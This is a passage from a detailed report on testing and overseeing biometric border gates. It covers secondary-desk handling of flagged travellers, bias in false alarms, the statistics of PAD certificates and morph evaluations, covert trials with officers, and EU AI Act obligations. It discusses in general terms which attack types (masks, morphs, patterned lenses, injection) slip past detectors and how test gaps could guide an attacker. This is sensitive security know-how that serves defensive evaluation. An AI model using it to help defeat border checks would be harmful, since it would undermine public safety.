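An officer should not clear a watchlist alarm because a traveller has a good explanation for wearing contact lenses, and the same applies to dilated pupils. Only an iris search without the lenses can clear it. If the traveller cannot remove them, the officer should use fingerprints or a face search instead.

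Officers should not pull at a face to find out whether it is a mask, because that would be painful and humiliating for a burns patient. It is safer to ask the traveller to speak, frown and turn in good light. If doubt remains, an officer with medical training or a specialist examiner should take over.

After several failed captures, the record should read "not checked", and an officer has to complete the check in another way.

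### Treating flagged travellers fairly

Because nearly everyone at the secondary desk will be honest, the officer should explain that an automatic check was inconclusive, say what will happen next and provide an interpreter if the traveller needs one. Long waits can also harm honest travellers, for example by making them miss a connecting flight.

Some travellers will fail the same check every time. If eye disease has permanently distorted one iris, the other may still be usable, but if both are distorted, the officer should move directly to another biometric. After a facial injury or recent surgery, the officer can rely on unchanged features, fingerprints and earlier pictures. Officers should not ask anyone to remove a medical dressing.

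Once an officer has confirmed such a traveller's identity, the agency could keep the new picture as a reference for later trips, if the traveller consents. This would spare an honest person most future interviews and would be safer than a note to ignore alarms, which someone else using the same passport could exploit.

A headscarf or turban normally leaves the face visible. It may hide the ears, so the officer can't compare them, but the officer should not treat this as suspicious. A traveller who wears a face veil should be able to lift it in a private room in front of female staff. Comparing partly covered faces is a poor alternative. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people relied more on the algorithm when medical masks covered the faces.

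If a detector wrongly flags one group more often than others, officers who see those alarms every day may start to think that fraud is more common in that group. Suppose that it wrongly flags 1% of 18,000 travellers from one group and 3% of 2,000 from another. The smaller group makes up 10% of the travellers but 25% of the false alarms (60 of 240). Officers may also correct these errors less well, since people are generally worse at matching faces of other ethnicities, as Mueller and colleagues note. The agency should measure false alarms for each group and fix the cameras, lighting or software responsible.

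The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. If an officer merely confirms the score on the screen, the decision is still automated in practice. To make a real decision, the officer needs evidence besides the score, time to consider it and the authority to overrule the machine. The officer should also record the reasons, and the traveller should have a way to challenge them.

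The right to a human decision is worth protecting because an officer, unlike a matcher, can ask about an operation or fetch an older photograph. However, the experiments on overturned answers show that human decisions are not always more accurate.

### Returning the result to those who set thresholds

The officer should close each case as a confirmed attack, an innocent alarm with a stated cause, or unresolved. Counting unresolved cases as innocent could understate the share of alarms that were correct. If 200 alarms produce 2 confirmed attacks, 170 innocent explanations and 28 unresolved cases, between 1% and 15% of the alarms were correct, provided the officers classified the 172 resolved cases correctly.

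The threshold team can use the causes of innocent alarms to decide what to change. If 90 of the 170 innocent alarms came from passports more than seven years old, the team could set a separate threshold for old photographs. If 60 came from one gate, it should check that gate's lamp before changing the threshold. Officers should also learn what later happened to the people they cleared, feedback that the Sydney staff rarely received.

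The team must also allow for officers' mistakes. If a detector raises ten correct morph alarms and officers wrongly clear three of them, the records will show only seven correct alarms, and the detector will look worse than it is. A manager might then raise the threshold, which would make the detector miss more morphs. To prevent this, a face-comparison specialist should regularly re-examine a sample of cleared cases without knowing what the first officer decided.

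## Testing whether the detection works

Checks at a secondary desk can show how many alarms were right, but the attackers whom the detector accepted never reach that desk. To find out how often a system misses attacks, testers have to attack it and count how many attempts it misses. Suppliers usually offer a laboratory certificate as proof that this has already been done.

### What a certificate covers

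The American laboratory iBeta issued a letter of this kind for Iris ID's iBar 600E, a device that captures irises and faces (Borgstrom, 2025). Over five weeks, testers tried to deceive its face PAD software with five attack species. They presented each species 150 times, with one genuine face for every three attacks. iBeta reported a missed-attack rate of 0% and found the product compliant with ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing PAD.

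No misses in 150 attempts does not mean that the product misses nothing. If its true missed-attack rate for a species is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^150. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) = 0.0198, or about 2%

A product that let through one in 50 attacks of that species would still get a perfect result in about one test in 20. A perfect result therefore rules out rates above 2% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The rule of thumb mentioned earlier for silicone masks, three divided by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer.

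Pooling all 750 attacks would lower the limit to 0.4%, but that limit applies to the average across five species, and an attacker uses only one. Suppose the product stops four species completely and misses 2% of attacks with the fifth. Its average miss rate is 0.4%, and it would get through the test without a miss about 5% of the time. An attacker who used the fifth species would succeed 2% of the time, which is five times the pooled limit.

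Neither figure applies to any species other than the five tested. Borgstrom does not name those five, so a buyer who has only the letter cannot tell whether the test included the masks or prints that worry the agency most. The test also covered only faces, so it provides no evidence about patterned contact lenses, even though the same device has an iris camera.

The 2% limit may be too low, because the attempts were probably not independent. If the testers had made ten masks and shown each one 15 times, and if success depended entirely on the mask, the 150 attempts would count as only ten independent trials. With no misses, the limit would then be 26%. A buyer should ask how many separate objects and people the laboratory used for each species.

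The test was in some ways harder for the detection system than a real attack would be. The people the artefacts imitated cooperated and supplied high-quality face samples, whereas a criminal may have only a picture from the internet. In other ways it was easier, because the testers had at most 24 hours per artefact species, while a patient attacker can take months.

Testers ran the device through a demonstration program on a Windows PC, which showed "Live", "Fake" or "Undecided". They counted "Undecided" as a failed attack. This is correct if the agency's gate sends undecided cases to an officer, but not if it lets the traveller retry until the result changes. The agency also needs to know how often honest travellers get "Undecided".

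Borgstrom leaves the false-alarm rate to a separate final report. The test had 250 genuine presentations, so even if none had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be 1.2%, or 240 false alarms a day at an airport with 20,000 daily e-gate users.

### The standard and the laboratory's levels

ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test presentation attack detection (PAD) and report the results. Testers choose which types of attack, or "species", to include, make artefacts of each, and present both the artefacts and genuine people to the system. They report a separate missed-attack rate for each species because a combined rate can hide one that the system often misses. The standard does not set a pass mark or list species that every laboratory must test.

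Laboratories fill part of that gap with test levels based on the attacker's effort. iBeta has three levels, and the Iris ID test was at Level 2, which used what Borgstrom calls "mid-level methods" of making artefacts. A Level 2 result is weak evidence of how well a system would detect attacks made with Level 3 resources. It is also unrelated to Level 2 in the European injection tests that the same laboratory sells, so a buyer who sees only "Level 2" in an offer would need to ask which test it refers to.

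A PAD certificate does not cover morphs, the matcher or the officers. Injection attacks need their own test, such as the one Burt (2026) reports in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*. The headline result of that test was also a perfect score, so the same arithmetic applies.

### Measuring how dangerous a morph is

The newer standard for morphs is ISO/IEC 20059, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025). Its main measure, morphing attack potential, accounts for the difference between morphs that work once on one product and morphs that work nearly every time on all of them. Testers use several recognition systems to compare each morph with several live pictures of both people blended in it. They calculate the share of morphs that match both people in at least r attempts on at least c systems.

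An agency that tried 1,000 morphs on two makes of gate, with three live pictures of each person, might get this invented result:

| Successful attempts for each person | On at least one make of gate | On both makes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 65% | 40% |
| All 3 | 50% | 25% |

The bottom right cell contains the 250 most dangerous morphs, which let both people through every time at both gates. The top left cell also includes morphs that worked only once, perhaps by luck. If the agency raised its match threshold, it could repeat the test and see which counts had fallen.

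The standard also includes error rates for morph detectors. The most useful one for a buyer is the share of morphs missed within any one cell. A detector might miss 10% of morphs overall (100 of 1,000) but 30% of the most dangerous ones (75 of 250). This pattern is plausible because a carefully made morph may both match better and leave fewer traces.

Biometric Update reported that Annalisa Franco used this measure in her research on how well matchers resist morphs. The results depend on the morphs, thresholds and live pictures the testers choose, so two laboratories can get different results for the same gate. ISO/IEC notes that such an evaluation is not a security evaluation. The evaluation does not measure whether a passport office would have accepted the photograph, and it does not cover masks and make-up, which fall under the PAD standard.

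### How many attacks to try

An agency that runs its own tests should first decide which missed-attack rate it can tolerate. The table gives the number of attacks it needs to run for each species to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that target.

| Misses during the test | Attacks needed for a target of 5% | Attacks needed for a target of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
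| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The agency has to choose a row before testing starts. If it keeps adding attacks after each miss until the result looks good, the 95% no longer holds.

With six species and five minutes per attack, the 5% target takes about 30 hours of testing and the 1% target about 150, if no attack gets through. The shortest test can also fail good products. A detector that misses only one attack in 1,000 would fail the 299-attack test about 26% of the time, because a single miss is enough to fail. It would pass the 628-attack test, which allows two misses, about 97% of the time. An agency with time for the longer test is less likely to reject a good supplier by chance.

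### Tests at the checkpoint

The first tests are acceptance tests, done on the installed equipment before the agency pays for it. Laboratory tests with steady light and patient volunteers don't reproduce the conditions at a terminal, where the sun is low, families are tired and the camera may be mounted at the wrong angle. *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit* (Kimery, 2026) describes the trial on the Progreso bridge, where systems from NEC, Paravision and AiFi were tested on live pedestrian traffic. An acceptance test also needs people attempting attacks in the same place and light.

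An attacker can choose the time of day as well as the type of attack. Suppose a gate near a window misses 10% of masks in low sun and none at other times. If testers spread 299 masks evenly over the day, they would present about 30 in low sun, and the gate would have a 4% chance of catching all of those. Testers should run a separate batch of at least 59 attacks in the worst light they can find.

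The second step is to try species that the supplier has not seen. Iris detectors missed most attacks of types left out of their training, and a test can reveal this weakness only if the agency keeps part of its list secret until the test is over. If a withheld species gets through, the supplier has to learn about it to fix the fault, and the agency will then need a new one for the next round. Few agencies can keep inventing species alone, so it makes sense for several countries to share a laboratory's collection.

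### Covert trials that include the officers

Testing the gate alone cannot show whether a monitoring officer would have noticed the mask, or whether the secondary desk would have let its wearer go. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an officer has a button to override the gate, but finding out whether officers use it in time takes a trial in which they do not know that an attack is coming.

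A senior official outside the checkpoint's chain of command should authorise each such trial in writing, after legal advice. A few people on site, including the airport police, have to know about it so that nobody gets hurt, and one of them must be able to stop it at once. The testers should carry proof of authorisation and end the trial as soon as an officer challenges them. A colleague should meet anyone who gets through before they reach the public area, and the agency has to remove the false crossing from its travel records but keep it in the test log.

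Some testers should be honest travellers with features that might arouse suspicion, such as a bandage or heavy make-up. Including them shows how officers treat innocent people and keeps staff from learning to assume that every tester is an attacker.

The log should record what happened at each stage. In the earlier example of mask attacks, 8% got past both PAD and the matcher. If officers overlooked half of those, 4% would succeed overall. Two agencies could both have this 4% rate, yet one could need better PAD and the other more alert officers.

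An agency could hardly run 299 covert attacks without staff noticing, but 59 in a year is only about five a month. If all 59 used the same species and none succeeded, the agency could conclude that fewer than 5% of such attacks get past both the machine and the officers. Managers should use the results to improve training and rosters. If they punish individuals, staff will warn each other about testers.

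### After an update

Replaying the reference set of stored pictures is the quickest check on new software, but this bypasses the camera and lamps. The agency should therefore also repeat some physical attacks, starting with the species that came closest to getting through last time. If PAD previously missed 1% of attacks using a species, three or more misses in 59 attempts would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so that result would be good reason to postpone the update.

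The certificate may need renewing too, since iBeta's result applies to version 2.5.3 of Iris ID's software.

### Inspecting travellers whom the gate accepted

Every test described so far uses attacks that somebody at the agency thought of. To find attacks that nobody there anticipated, the agency can send a random sample of accepted travellers to a full inspection, which includes a new live picture, a fingerprint check if the passport stores fingerprints, and a close look at the face. A computer should choose the travellers, because officers might choose by appearance. The inspectors should also receive flagged travellers without being told which are which, because they may be less careful with people they know the system accepted.

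At ten minutes each, 50 inspections a day would take one officer a little over eight hours. An airport with 20,000 e-gate users a day would then inspect 18,250 of its 7.3 million crossings a year. If none of those inspections uncovered an attacker, the agency could be 95% confident that attackers made up fewer than about one in 6,000 accepted travellers. That could still be as many as 1,200 attackers a year.

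If the inspections found two attackers, each would represent 400 crossings, so the best estimate would be 800 missed attacks. With only two cases, the true number could be from about 100 to 2,900. If alarms had caught another 400 attackers in the same year, the system would have detected about a third of all attacks, though the true share could be from 12% to 80%. The estimate of missed attacks is crude, and too low if the full inspection misses some attackers, but it is the only figure in the programme that includes attacks nobody expected.

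### What European law will require

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems classified as high-risk to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their results. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a phrase that fits patterned glasses and arguably a silicone mask. Suppliers must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. However, the article sets no missed-attack rate and doesn't require a separate figure for each species of attack, so an agency that wants either has to put it in the contract.

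The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to build systems so that the people overseeing them can notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and overrule the result. For remote biometric identification (identifying people without their active involvement), two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Border, migration and law enforcement authorities are exempt from this double check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

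Whether these rules cover a particular checkpoint depends on what its software does. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples:

| System | Position in the draft |
|---|---|
| E-gate that compares a traveller with the passport photograph | Not remote identification |
| The same gate, if it also searches a criminal database | Remote identification, so high-risk |
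| Live face identification at a border crossing | High-risk |
| PAD within a system that detects or identifies people | May be high-risk |
| Morph detection when checking a passport at the border | Outside the border category, as document verification |
| Morph detection when deciding on a visa | High-risk |

The draft EU guidelines are hard to apply in places. They treat a terrorism watchlist check at the entrance to a public event as not remote if people knowingly step up to the camera. Travellers at an e-gate do the same, yet a database search there counts as remote. It is unclear whether presentation attack detection (PAD) in a gate that only verifies passports would count as remote. The guidelines are not binding, and Jones Day expected the final version before the duties begin (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

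Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that a change to the Act, in force since 27 July, postponed these high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A gate that opens in November 2027 and isn't changed could therefore run for almost three years before it has to comply.

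According to eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, AI components in service in those databases before 2 August 2027 have even longer to comply, until 31 December 2030. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

*QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) reports that private companies providing trust services, such as electronic signatures, must have tests for presentation attacks, injection attacks and matcher performance by the end of 2026. That deadline falls before Europe's general rules on robustness apply to border gates. Britain is outside the AI Act, but it has set accuracy thresholds and watchlist safeguards for live face recognition in immigration enforcement, according to *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026).

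### Secrecy and public accountability

Agencies have a good reason not to publish all their test results, which can show an attacker which species to use. Suppose a gate misses 1% of attacks with each of five species and 42% of attacks with a sixth. An attacker who picks a species at random has about an 8% chance of getting past PAD, but one who has read the test report has a 42% chance. Secrecy helps less once a gang has tried a few species or bought the same product to practise on, and it is no longer needed once the agency fixes the fault.

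Complete secrecy is also risky, because an agency that alone knows about a weakness can leave it unfixed for years while outsiders see only the supplier's perfect score. Even the British inspectors had no missed-attack rate to compare from one visit to the next.

In its face PAD evaluation, NIST published error rates but withheld the names of most attack types, which is a workable model for a border agency. The agency could publish the number of attack types tested, the worst missed-attack rate and the date of the last covert trial, but not the types themselves, the site or the threshold. It could delay publishing the worst rate for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while the supplier repairs the fault. Inspectors and a parliamentary committee should see the full results at once, in private if necessary. The agency should also publish false-alarm rates for different groups of travellers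 without delay, because these rates give an attacker very little help and the people who keep being stopped have a strong claim to know them.
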